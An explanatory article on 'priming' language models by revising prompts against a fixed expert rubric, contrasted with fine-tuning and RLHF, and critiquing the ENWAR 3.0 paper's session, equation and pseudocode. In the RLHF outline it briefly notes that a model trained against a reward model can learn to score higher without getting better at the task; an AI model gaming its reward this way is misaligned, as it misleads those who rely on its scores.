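# Priming a language model with examples and a fixed expert rubric instead of fine-tuning it

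## Language models, prompts, weights and rewards

LLM priming prepares a language model for a task by changing only the text it receives, without further training. An expert gives the model instructions and a few worked examples, scores its answer against a fixed list of criteria, and rewrites the prompt until the score is high enough. Nazar, Celik and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure under that name in *ENWAR 3.0*, a paper on wireless links to moving vehicles. They say it was inspired by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. Priming and RLHF share much of their vocabulary but work quite differently.

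### A distribution over answers

A language model continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the step repeats until the answer is complete. Call the answer y, the text that the model starts from c (for context), and the numbers inside the model w (for weights). The model is then a probability distribution over answers:

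p(y | c, w)

This reads "the probability of answer y, given context c and weights w". This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's individual tokens. If "New" has probability 0.9 as the first token and "York" has probability 0.8 as the next, the answer begins "New York" with probability 0.72. Because the software usually draws tokens at random, the same c and w can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on another.

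The weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever a user types.

The prompt is the text somebody writes for the model, which includes instructions, the question and perhaps some examples. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines context as every token that goes into the model when it generates text. Context includes the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, tool descriptions and tool results. This matters for priming because earlier turns affect the model's next answer. If an expert types "4 out of 10, give your reasons" into a running conversation, the model's next answer is affected by both that remark and the bad answer before it.

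It also helps to split c into two parts. The instructions and examples stay the same from one use to the next, while the case (a patient, a review, a set of sensor readings) is new each time. Revising a prompt means changing the instructions or examples.

### Two ways to change an answer

One can change p(y | c, w) by replacing only the context, which gives p(y | c′, w), or only the weights, which gives p(y | c, w′).

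Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives one example of changing the context and one of changing the weights. Putting "Acting as a burnt out employee" in front of the request "Write me an email summarizing my last month of work" changes the email but not the weights. To show the effect of different weights, Lambert gives two models the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only had its initial training on raw text, answered George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model after further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

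A third route, activation steering, alters the model's intermediate calculations while it runs, without changing the text or the weights. In the notation, it changes the function p. Like most work on w, it requires access to the model's internals. Many of the strongest models are available only as an online service, and customers control little besides c unless the vendor also sells fine-tuning.

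The two changes also differ in reach. A new context affects the model only where someone supplies it, while new weights affect how that copy of the model answers every question, including questions nobody had in mind during training.

### Few-shot examples

The simplest way to change c, apart from giving an instruction, is to show the model what a finished answer looks like. Here is a prompt in three lines:

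```
Best soup in town → positive
Great food, rude waiter → mixed
We waited an hour and left hungry →
```

The likely continuation is "negative", although that word doesn't appear in the prompt and no line states the task. Two worked inputs are enough to convey the task, the format and roughly what kind of label belongs after the arrow. These worked inputs are called few-shot examples. A prompt with a single example is one-shot, and a prompt with an instruction but no examples is zero-shot.

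The practice and this vocabulary go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. A 2019 model had already answered questions from its prompt alone, but it got only 4% right on Natural Questions, a standard test. Brown and colleagues scaled the model up to 175 billion weights. Without changing its weights, they then tested it on more than two dozen datasets with zero, one or many examples in the prompt. "Many" usually meant between 10 and 100, because the context could hold only 2,048 tokens.

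In the first large study of prompting in place of training, examples helped, and they helped larger models more. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. But GPT-3 struggled on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, even with a full set of examples, and it had trouble with some reading-comprehension tests.

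Five years after GPT-3, how examples in a prompt work is still largely unknown, according to *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a partial explanation.

Models have since become much better at following plain instructions, and many prompts now contain no examples, but vendors still recommend including them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists examples among the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of an answer. It advises choosing examples that resemble the real use and vary enough to keep the model from picking up an accidental pattern. If every "positive" review in the prompt above mentioned soup, for instance, the model might label a review positive because it mentions soup.

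Repeatedly revising a prompt is likely to lengthen it, and a longer prompt is not always better. Anthropic's guide to context engineering recommends a small set of varied, typical examples instead of an attempt to list every edge case. It also reports that models recall what is in the context less accurately as the context grows. Small changes can also hurt performance. Lambert notes that formatting alone can reduce a model's score on a test from 60% to nearly zero, and that a strong model's performance is easier to ruin than to improve slightly.

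### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights w. Somebody collects inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm changes w in many small steps to make those answers more probable. Brown and colleagues say this usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. They name strong performance as the main advantage. The disadvantages they list are the need for a new dataset for every task and the risk that the model learns quirks of the dataset that do not hold elsewhere.

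The number of examples needed has since fallen a little, but it is still far more than a busy specialist will write by hand. According to Lambert, a few thousand examples can now change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of tests, though these gains do not always carry over to harder abilities.

Anthropic's *Intro to prompting* warns that fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general knowledge while learning something specific. Prompting leaves that knowledge intact. Anyone can also read a prompt to see what the model received, which nobody can do with a few billion altered weights. In its best practices for prompt engineering, OpenAI recommends trying zero-shot first, then few-shot, and fine-tuning only if neither has worked. This order makes sense just for the time it saves, because a failed prompt wastes minutes, while fine-tuning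 requires a dataset before the first attempt. The order doesn't indicate how often the first two steps will be enough.

### Rubric, reward and judge

Anyone who changes a model's prompt or weights needs a way to tell whether its answers have improved. This is easy for a sum or a multiple-choice question. A medical summary or a justified engineering decision may have no single right answer to compare with, so a rubric can be used to judge it instead.

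A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request from a museum curator, who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, each from a different culture and period. Some items are hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts, and others are principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a response includes five artifacts, but they may well disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant.

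Lambert's rubrics are mostly specific to one request each, and they are used to train a model's weights. Priming uses one rubric for all the answers and keeps it fixed while the prompt is revised. If the rubric changed too, the score could rise just because the grading had become more lenient.

The reward is the single number that the rubric gives to an answer. Nazar and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10. Write R(y) for the reward of answer y to a particular input. Since the model can give many different answers to that input, what one would like to raise is the average:

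average reward = Σ p(y | c, w) · R(y), summed over all possible answers y

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, one worth 9 and one worth 4, each half the time. The average is 6.5. A prompt that makes the better answer come up four times in five raises the average to 8, and fine-tuning could produce the same shift. With R fixed, only c and w in the formula can change.

The judge is whoever applies the rubric, either a human expert or another language model. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human judgement of which answer is better costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's judgements are consistent but biased. Bias is the bigger problem for a loop that keeps revising until the judge is satisfied, because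 averaging over more scores reduces noise but not bias.

### RLHF in outline

RLHF also starts from human judgements, and uses them to change w. In the standard version, developers first fine-tune a model on good question-and-answer pairs so that it responds to requests at all. Next they collect a large number of human comparisons between answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Then the first model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model replaces the human judges after the second step, and can score far more answers than they could. But it only approximates what people want, and a model trained against it for too long can learn to score higher without getting any better at the task. The process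 is also expensive. Lambert puts the data budgets that kept many open projects away from RLHF at between $100,000 and $1 million.

### What a revised prompt might replace

Many tasks have a much smaller budget. A hospital department or a network operator may have two specialists who can spend an afternoon carefully scoring a few dozen answers. That is too few to train a dependable reward model, and well below the usual numbers for fine-tuning. The organization may also not want to train a model, or its vendor may not allow it. How far can a revised prompt replace training in such cases?

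With w fixed, prompting is limited to the distributions that some context c can produce. If a good answer is improbable under every prompt a person could think to write, only new weights will help. When some prompt already makes a good answer fairly probable, the difficulty is finding that prompt, and a few dozen scores with comments might be enough. Which case holds presumably varies from task to task, as it did for GPT-3 with TriviaQA and ANLI. Lambert generally expects that prompting gains less than better data or better training algorithms do, but that the gain can still be substantial in a finished product.

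Priming assumes the second case holds. It consists of generating an answer, scoring it against the rubric, revising the prompt, and repeating until the score passes.

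## The procedure step by step, in the system that introduced it

The priming loop comes from ENWAR 3.0, a system for keeping a fast radio link to a moving car. Nazar and colleagues published it on 4 May 2026, and most of their paper is about sensors and radio. Priming prepares the language model that coordinates the system's other parts, and how impressive a primed model is depends partly on how hard its job was.

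### What the model has to do

The link to the car uses millimetre waves, which carry a lot of data but fail when a bus blocks them. It needs one of 64 narrow beams, and trying them all takes too long while the car is moving. A roadside station monitors the road with a camera, radar and LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), and the car supplies its GPS position. A second station nearby can take over the link. New readings arrive every 300 milliseconds.

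Specialised neural networks, each trained separately, predict the best beam and the chance of a blockage over the next second and a half. Each predictor has 15 versions, one for every combination of the four sensors, so the system can do without the camera in fog or without GPS when it is jammed. A classifier flags unreliable sensors. A separate policy, which Nazar and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on artificially degraded data, recommends which version of each predictor to use. Handover follows a fixed rule. The car switches to the second station after a long blockage if that station offers more power, or when the second station's power has exceeded the first's by a set margin for five readings in a row.

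The language model gets all of this as text. It chooses which predictors to call, calls them, and writes a report with the beam, the handover decision and the reasons for both. The main experiments used Llama 3.2-3B, a small model with about three billion weights. After priming, the model should call each predictor it needs exactly once, and its reasons should match both the state of the sensors and the policy's recommendation.

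A good prompt can stop the language model from ignoring the blockage network's output, misreporting it or requesting it twice, but even a perfect one can't make that network or the other predictors more accurate. ENWAR is a fairly easy case for changing the prompt instead of the weights, because the knowledge of radio is in other components and the language model mostly lacks a clear description of what its report should contain.

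### The rubric and the settings

Priming takes place before the system goes into use. For each case the model receives the sensor data, some notes from the system's long-term memory and the policy's recommendation, and it answers with its calls and its reasons. A human expert scores the answer on three axes:

- correctness, meaning valid decisions on beam, blockage and handover;
- justification of the choice of predictors, which should fit the policy's recommendation and the condition of the sensors;
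- clarity, meaning an explanation that is well structured, complete and free of repetition.

The three together give the reward, from 0 to 10.

Nazar and colleagues describe the criteria in two other ways. In their account of the experiments, reviewers looked at the structure of the content, the correctness of the calls and the depth of the reasoning. The opening prompt of their example session lists the three axes and adds a score for "reasoning skills" and a penalty for repeated calls. The versions overlap a good deal, but they could rank answers differently, because a judge who rewards depth will tend to prefer longer answers than one who punishes repetition may prefer. A fixed rubric needs one wording that the judge always uses.

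The reward threshold τ was 8.5 and the iteration cap J was 20. Nazar and colleagues ran ten independent priming sessions, and on average the reward passed the threshold within four prompt cycles, for a total of about 40 scored answers.

They take this quick convergence as a sign of stable reasoning patterns rather than behaviour that depends on one particular prompt, but it is weak evidence for that. The four-cycle figure measures how soon the judge was satisfied, and it would be the same if every session had ended with a prompt that worked only for its own case.

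### The published session

The paper's appendix contains one full session, set at a busy intersection in daytime with three vehicles near a stop sign. The radar is 42.1% degraded, well over the system's limit of 30%, so the policy recommends a beam predictor that uses camera, GPS and LiDAR, and a blockage predictor that uses only the camera. The blockage predictor gives a 0.98 probability of a blockage. The best beam for the first station is number 40, with a power of 0.1226, and the best for the second is number 38, with a power of 0.1493.

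The right decision is to hand the car over and use beam 38. The model needed little reasoning to reach it, because its context already included the handover component's conclusion that the conditions were satisfied and the car should move to the second station.

In the first prompt, the expert asked for a beam and its properties, the blockage status and a decision on handover, and explained how the response would be scored. The model described the scene and gave several reasons for using the camera-only blockage predictor, but it named no beam and did not mention handover. It had also called two of the components twice. The expert scored the response 2.4.

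Along with that score, the expert told the model to justify the handover, include more of the objects it had detected, with details, and not call anything more than once. The second answer, a few lines long, listed the LiDAR detections and the positions of objects in the camera image, and recommended the handover based on each station's power. It scored 7.3, even though it still didn't name a beam, which the first prompt had explicitly asked for.

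The comment accompanying the score of 7.3 gave a complete format for the answer. It had eight headings (environment, sensor condition, the policy's selection, trajectory, blockage, handover, beam and perception), each with a line on what to put there. The third answer filled in all eight, recommended the handover and beam 38, and scored 9.1. This was above τ, so the session ended with a final instruction to the model to maintain this quality from then on.

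The answer that scored 9.1 contains a mistake. It recommends the handover partly because the second station's beam is better aligned with the car, whose bearing it gives as 52.92°. But that is the bearing between the car and the first station, so it can't show how well the second station's beam is aimed. Even by that bearing, the first station's beam is better aligned, since it is centred on 51.89°, about one degree off, while the second station's is centred on 50.86°, about two degrees off. The recommendation is still right, because the first link is blocked and the second has more power. The expert either missed the error or deducted less than a point for it.

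The main text gives a shorter version of the session that doesn't quite match the one in the appendix. In the shorter version, the first answer already recommends the handover but still scores 2.4, so it's hard to say how much of the jump to 7.3 came from adding the handover.

### Telling the model what the rubric rewards

The reward rose by 6.7 points over the session, 4.9 after the first comment and 1.8 after the second. The eight headings in the second comment match, word for word, a template that Nazar and colleagues print separately as the main priming prompt, so the expert presumably had them before the session started. The clarity axis rewards complete, well-structured answers, and the headings define what a complete answer is, so part of the gain came from telling the model what the rubric rewards. If the expert had pasted the headings into the first prompt, the first answer might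 have passed.

The session also contains no few-shot examples, although the described procedure includes them. The expert added only instructions and scores. The closest thing to an example is the model's own third answer, which stays in the conversation as a pattern for later answers.

Showing a model the criteria works without any loop. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a trained model writes a rubric for each medical question, and the answering model receives the rubric with the question. It answers once, and the prompt includes a warning that the rubric may be incomplete or wrong.

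Points gained this way may mean little outside that rubric. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit answers to 105 health questions so that they met every criterion of one rubric. The edited answers did not reliably score higher on a second rubric for the same questions. An expert had written one rubric and a model the other, so the two may have differed more than two experts' rubrics would. Still, a higher score is weaker evidence of a better answer when the model has seen the rubric.

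### The missing control

Nazar and colleagues do not report a test of whether the repetition itself helped. Such a test would give a fresh copy of the model, with no earlier turns, a single prompt containing all the expert's instructions and the same case. The same judge would then score the result without knowing where it came from. If it also scored about 9.1, the rounds of scoring were useful only for finding out what to write in the prompt. If it scored lower, something in the earlier exchange was helping.

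In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on other tasks. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and tested them on 15 models. When a model received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list in a fresh prompt, it scored on average 95.1% of what it scored with the original instruction. When the pieces arrived one per turn, performance fell by 39% on average.

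Laban and colleagues also tested two models on conversations in which the user gave the pieces one at a time and then repeated them all in a last message. This is closest to the ENWAR session, where the full format came after two poor answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.4 with the pieces spread out, 66.5 when the user repeated them at the end, and 84.4 with the single list. Laban and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to models relying too much on their own earlier wrong answers. In the ENWAR session, the 2.4 answer was still in the context when the model wrote its third answer.

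The same thing happens with small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) repeated the comparison on school maths problems with five models, including a Llama 3.2-3B like ENWAR's. All five performed at least 31% worse when the information came in pieces.

These experiments differ from priming in two ways that probably matter. Their early turns lacked facts that the model needed to solve the problem, whereas ENWAR's model had all the sensor data from the start and lacked only a description of the report. Also, the simulated users never scored or corrected an answer, as the ENWAR expert did. So the size of the loss they measured does not apply to ENWAR. But the final prompt alone could quite possibly have scored as high as the whole session, or higher. Testing this would take one more prompt and one more score per session.

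### Equation 7

Nazar and colleagues also give the loop as a formula, their equation 7. With the subscripts simplified, it is

θ ← θ + ∇θ E[ Rθ(s, a) ], where a is drawn from π(a | s)

Here s is the case, a is the model's answer, π is the model's distribution over answers, and Rθ is the reward from a rubric with parameters θ. E is the average over answers, and ∇θ gives the direction of change in θ that raises the average reward fastest. The formula moves θ a step in that direction.

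Nazar and colleagues define θ as the parameters of the rubric, and add that the model's weights stay unchanged. If θ were the weights, this would be a normal reinforcement-learning update like the one in RLHF. Their definition conflicts with the rest of the procedure, in which the rubric is fixed. The update also cannot improve the answers, because the distribution π does not depend on θ. It can only raise the average by grading the same answers more leniently.

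Suppose an answer scores 3 for correctness, 5 for justification and 9 for clarity. With equal weights, the reward is 5.67. Equation 7 has no step size and doesn't keep the weights summing to one, so this example assumes a step of 0.01 and an equal adjustment to each weight to restore the sum. After one update, the weights are 30.7% for correctness, 32.7% for justification and 36.7% for clarity, and the reward is 5.85. After enough updates, clarity has all the weight and the reward is 9, which is above τ, even though the answer hasn't changed and its decisions are still mostly wrong.

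There is no sign that anyone did this in practice. The formula looks like the RLHF update with a new definition of θ attached. What the expert changes in the session is the text that the model reads. In the notation of the previous section, that is

c ← Revise(c, y, r, comment)

where r is the reward of answer y. The goal is still a higher average reward, but only c changes. No gradient comes into it, because the expert reads the answer and writes a sentence or two.

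Like ENWAR, *Preference Driven Refinement of Prompts* compares its method to RLHF. It describes a loop in which programmers add the parts they like in a model's code to the prompt as positive examples and the parts they dislike as negative ones, and it calls this process analogous to RLHF.

### The pseudocode

The appendix also has pseudocode for the loop, though it would not work if taken literally. For each case, it sets a counter j to zero and then repeats four steps: generate an answer, have the expert score it, modify the prompt if the score is τ or lower, and add one to j. After the last case, it returns a "Primed LLM".

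The stopping condition is reversed. The loop repeats *until* the score is at or below the threshold τ and the counter j is at or below the cap J. In the published session, it would have stopped after the first answer, which scored 2.4, whereas an answer scoring 9.1 would have made it continue. Nazar and colleagues surely meant "while" instead of "until". Even with that change, the loop allows one answer too many, because j starts at zero and a cap of 20 therefore permits 21 answers.

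The more serious problem is that the procedure has no way to report failure. When the loop reaches the cap, the algorithm goes on to the next case, and at the end it returns a primed model whether every case passed in the first round or every answer scored 3. The pseudocode describes its output as a model that "consistently" scores above τ, but no step checks this.

It is also unclear what the algorithm returns. The model's weights don't change, so "Primed LLM" can only mean the original model plus some text. But the step that modifies the prompt applies to one case at a time, and no variable carries the improved instructions to the next case. Read strictly, the procedure discards these instructions after each case, although they are all it produces.

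A version of a single priming session without these faults could look like this:

```
Given:  a model with weights w, which never change
        a case x and a first prompt c
        a fixed rubric R, threshold τ = 8.5, cap J = 20

for j = 1 to J:
    y ← an answer drawn from p(y | c, x, w)
    r ← R(x, y)                          # the judge applies the rubric
    add (j, c, y, r) to the log
    if r > τ:
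        return ACCEPTED, c, log
    if j < J:
        c ← Revise(c, y, r, comment)     # the expert changes the text

return FAILED, log
```

In the published session, the rewards at j = 1, 2 and 3 are 2.4, 7.3 and 9.1, and the algorithm returns ACCEPTED with the context that produced the third answer. If the procedure fails, the log shows which prompt came closest, and someone has to decide whether to try a different model, collect data for fine-tuning or give up on the task. Lowering τ or loosening R after a failure would start a new experiment, whose scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

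To "revise" the prompt, the expert may either rewrite it and start a new conversation or add a comment to the existing one, as in ENWAR. In the second case, the accepted c includes the weak answers and all the scores. Copying only the expert's instructions into a new prompt therefore produces a different c, which no judge has accepted.

With several cases, each session can start from the prompt c that the previous session returned. But a sentence in the prompt that helps with a broken radar may worsen the answer for a broken camera, so the final prompt needs another run on all the earlier cases. Neither the pseudocode nor the description of the experiments includes this run.

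### What the paper leaves out

A reader who wanted to repeat the experiment, or to judge how much the 8.5 is worth, would need several facts that Nazar and colleagues do not give:

- How many experts scored the answers. They write of "human reviewers", with no number, and do not state whether the person who wrote the comments also gave the next score.
- How well the experts agreed. If two of them typically differ by a point, one expert's 9.1 could be another's 8.1, which is a fail.
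- How much each axis counts. An answer with 6 for correctness and 10 for each of the others gets 8.67 and passes if all three count equally. If correctness counts for half, it gets 8.0 and fails.
- The spread across the ten sessions. An average of four cycles would fit ten sessions of four cycles each. It would also fit seven sessions of two, two of three, and one that ran to the cap of 20 and perhaps never passed. Nazar and colleagues do not state that all ten passed.
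- What a cycle is. The published session has three scored answers but four messages from the expert, so it could count as three cycles or four.
- How many cases they used, whether the sessions shared any, and which session's context went into the finished system.

The paper's table of settings lists the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, as 0.2, but the text next to it gives 0.5. At the higher setting, the same prompt produces more varied answers, so a single pass is more likely to be luck.

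The other inconsistency is about whether the language model was fine-tuned. The section on priming says that the model's weights do not change. But the sections on computing requirements list LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small number of added weights, among the techniques that keep the system fast. Nazar and colleagues may have applied LoRA only to the predictors. If they also applied it to the language model, some of what they credit to priming could come from training.

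## What priming changes in a model and how long it lasts

Priming changes only what the model reads, not its weights w. If x is the case to be decided, y is the model's answer, and c is the text that the priming sessions produced, priming replaces p(y | x, w) with p(y | c, x, w), so any effect it has must come from c. Fine-tuning changes the weights to w′, which gives p(y | x, w′) and needs no extra text in the prompt.

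A fixed prompt template is harder to tell apart from priming because both put text in front of the case. If both contain the same words, the model's calculation is the same. The difference is that someone writes a template once, whereas in priming an expert rewrites the text in response to scores. A primed context may also include the earlier answers and their scores.

Stored memory is a database outside the model. It keeps growing while the system runs, unlike the priming text, which was finished before the system went into use. In ENWAR, it records which sensors failed, how long blockages lasted and which predictors did well, such as a radar-based blockage predictor that succeeded in fog. Software looks up relevant entries and copies them into the context.

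### Deleting the context

Nazar and colleagues write that during priming the model "internalizes structured reasoning patterns", and that once deployed it no longer relies on the explicit template. But if an engineer finishes a session with a score of 9.1, then opens a new conversation with the same model and pastes in the same sensor readings without the instructions, the model computes p(y | x, w) with the same input x and weights w as before priming. The distribution of answers and the average reward are therefore the same as before priming.

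Software therefore has to save the priming text and put it in front of every new case. If an operator copies only the weights to another roadside station, the model there is unprimed. Putting the saved text in front of a newer model produces a different distribution, and how well it scores is unknown until someone tests it.

The description of the running system leaves unclear what text the model receives at each call. Nazar and colleagues write that priming removes the need for heavy templates, but a few lines later they describe software that frames the incoming readings in a "structured instruction template". With fixed weights, the gains can last only if that template or the saved conversation is present at every call. In that case, "internalizes" is a loose word for using the text in the prompt.

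### What examples in a context do

In-context learning is when examples in the context change a model's answers without changing its weights. Despite the name, the examples often do something simpler than teach the model the task.

Examples in a prompt show the model what format to answer in. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) took worked examples of school maths problems and replaced parts of them with "xxx": first the questions, then the solutions too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step, but examples with only the closing phrase left still beat a prompt with no examples. This was largely because the marking software took the last number in an answer as the result, while models without examples often put the result in a box. When Cheng and colleagues made the software read the box, the prompt without examples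 did best.

Examples also indicate which task the model should do. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, summarise two earlier findings on this. Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels and found that accuracy on several classification tasks hardly dropped, so the labels can't have been teaching much. Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as Bayesian inference: the model has met many tasks in training, and each example makes some of them more likely. In symbols:

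p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, task) · p(task | examples), summed over tasks

Suppose that before any examples, the task "label the review as positive or negative" has probability 0.2 and all other tasks combined have 0.8. Suppose a line such as "Best soup in town → positive" has probability 0.5 under the labelling task and 0.05 otherwise. One such line raises the probability of the labelling task to 0.71, a second raises it to 0.96, and a third adds little. A clear instruction can have the same effect without any examples.

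Sometimes, though, the context has to supply the rule. If a network operator labels road conditions "K4" and "K9", the model won't have learned what those codes mean in training, and examples with random labels would be useless. Models can learn new rules from context to some extent. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it could generally use them in sensible sentences.

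The ENWAR expert's eight headings mostly conveyed the format.

### Whether examples still help

For many recent models, adding examples makes answers worse. Dwivedi and Soni had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They scored the models by F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 8 |
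|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B did poorly without examples and much better with one, but with eight it lost nearly all of that gain. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of all without examples and scored lower whenever it was given any. The exact scores may depend heavily on the particular examples, because Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set in one order. Two examples also cover at most two of the four categories, which might have biased the models towards those two. This can't fully explain the results, because eight examples can cover all four categories and Llama 3.3 still did worse with eight than with none.

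Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-3B, the model ENWAR uses, on two sets of maths problems. With the marking corrected, it did best without examples. Examples helped the smaller Llama 3.2-1B and the older Llama 2-7B, presumably because those models were worse at producing the steps on their own.

The results are mixed for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models excellent worked solutions to problems that closely resembled the one they had to solve. On problems from AIME 2025, a hard maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models tended to treat the new problem as if it were the old one. In one case, an example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18 led a model to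 use the same sums in a problem about divisibility by 22, where they didn't apply.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), by contrast, reports that the reasoning models QwQ and R1 improved steadily on maths as the number of worked examples grew, while Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, got worse. Two Qwen3 models did worse on geometry and number theory with 128 examples when the experimenters switched off the models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and found that performance declined. The choice of examples may explain the conflict, because Wang and colleagues chose close matches, which are the easiest to copy from, and used no more than three.

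According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model that has had only its initial training, longer worked examples generally raised scores on a standard maths test. On harder problems, examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so the developers used none.

An expert priming a model should therefore test the prompt without its examples before deciding to keep them. It may also help to replace an example with the lesson it contains. Wang and colleagues had models compare the example with the new problem, write down which methods carry over, and then solve the problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%. The comments in the ENWAR session already state lessons of this kind.

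### How instructions fade

The effect of priming ends when the priming text leaves the context, but it can weaken before that. A model uses earlier text through attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a share of influence on the next one, with the shares adding up to one. If the shares were equal, a 100-token instruction would get half the attention in a context of 200 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000.

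Real attention is uneven, so Xiang (2026) measured the fading directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave models two different prompts followed by the same passage and compared the models' internal states along the passage. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. A tenfold increase in t therefore left about 20% to 28% of the difference. The passages were unrelated to the prompts and at most about 2,000 tokens long. In a real conversation, the model's earlier answers also carry the instruction forward, at least if they followed it.

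*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven recent models would keep following a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, through related requests that never repeated it. On average, the models met both the rule and the request in 90.9% of cases at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. Results varied widely by model. DeepSeek-v4-Flash never failed, while Gemini-3.1-Pro succeeded only 62.4% of the time and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In a longer test without Gemini, the success rate was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. Some of the paper's breakdowns don't match its totals, so small differences deserve little weight.

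In 70 of those 79 failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when asked. Asking a primed system what its instructions are therefore doesn't show an operator whether it follows them.

*Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as the distance between a model's answers and those of a reference that keeps to the goal. It argues that under mild assumptions this distance settles at a stable level, which is one reason the average might stay flat.

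In other experiments, the effect faded much faster. *DIAL* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to follow a prompt line naming a concept to express in its answers. When the line appeared only in the first of ten turns, the model lost the concept from the second turn on. By the tenth turn it scored 0.12, about the same as with no steering (0.16). A version that adjusted the model's internal state at every token scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

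The obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction. In a single example conversation from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), every response had to begin with the letter r. An ordinary system obeyed at turn 1 but failed at turns 4 and 10. A system that kept putting the rule back into the context also failed at turn 4, but obeyed at turn 10. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, putting the rule before each request recovered 62% of the lost compliance and made the text 13% longer. But when the user had changed the rule and the software kept inserting the old one, models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. ENWAR could also follow an outdated rule if the operator changed the handover margin and forgot to edit the saved text.

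How much fading matters for ENWAR depends on whether each set of readings starts a new conversation, which Nazar and colleagues don't specify. A new set arrives every 300 milliseconds. If they all went into one conversation at 200 tokens each, they would fill the model's 128,000-token context in just over three minutes. Starting a new conversation each time with the saved text and the latest readings would be far more sensible, and the model would then never handle more than one case after reading the instructions.

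The multi-turn losses described earlier have a different cause, because in those conversations the user supplied the task in pieces. Laban and colleagues found that the models' best attempts got only slightly worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to missing ability. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues brought small models back to 92–100% of their single-turn performance by training them on their own single-turn behaviour. Starting afresh with one complete text avoids both this problem and fading.

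### ENWAR's component test

Nazar and colleagues tested how much each part of ENWAR contributes by adding the parts to a plain prompt, separately and together. These are the scores for Llama 3.2-3B with all four sensors:

| Setup | Reasoning correctness |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.4% |
| Learned routing | 78.3% |
| Memory | 81.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one pass | 82.2% |
| Priming | 82.5% |
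| Step-by-step reasoning, memory and routing | 84.9% |
| Priming, memory and routing | 86.0% |
| Full system | 87.3% |

Learned routing is the policy that recommends which sensors to use. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model works through intermediate steps before answering. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes chain of thought with worked examples of such steps from chain of thought with only an instruction. In the ENWAR test, the model reasoned this way in one pass, and no expert scored its answers.

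Used alone, priming raised the score by 13.1 points, memory by 12.5 and routing by 8.9. If these gains were independent, combining all three would have raised the plain prompt's score above 100%, but the combined score was 86.0%. The three parts must therefore provide much of the same help, some of which may just be a clearer idea of what the answer should contain.

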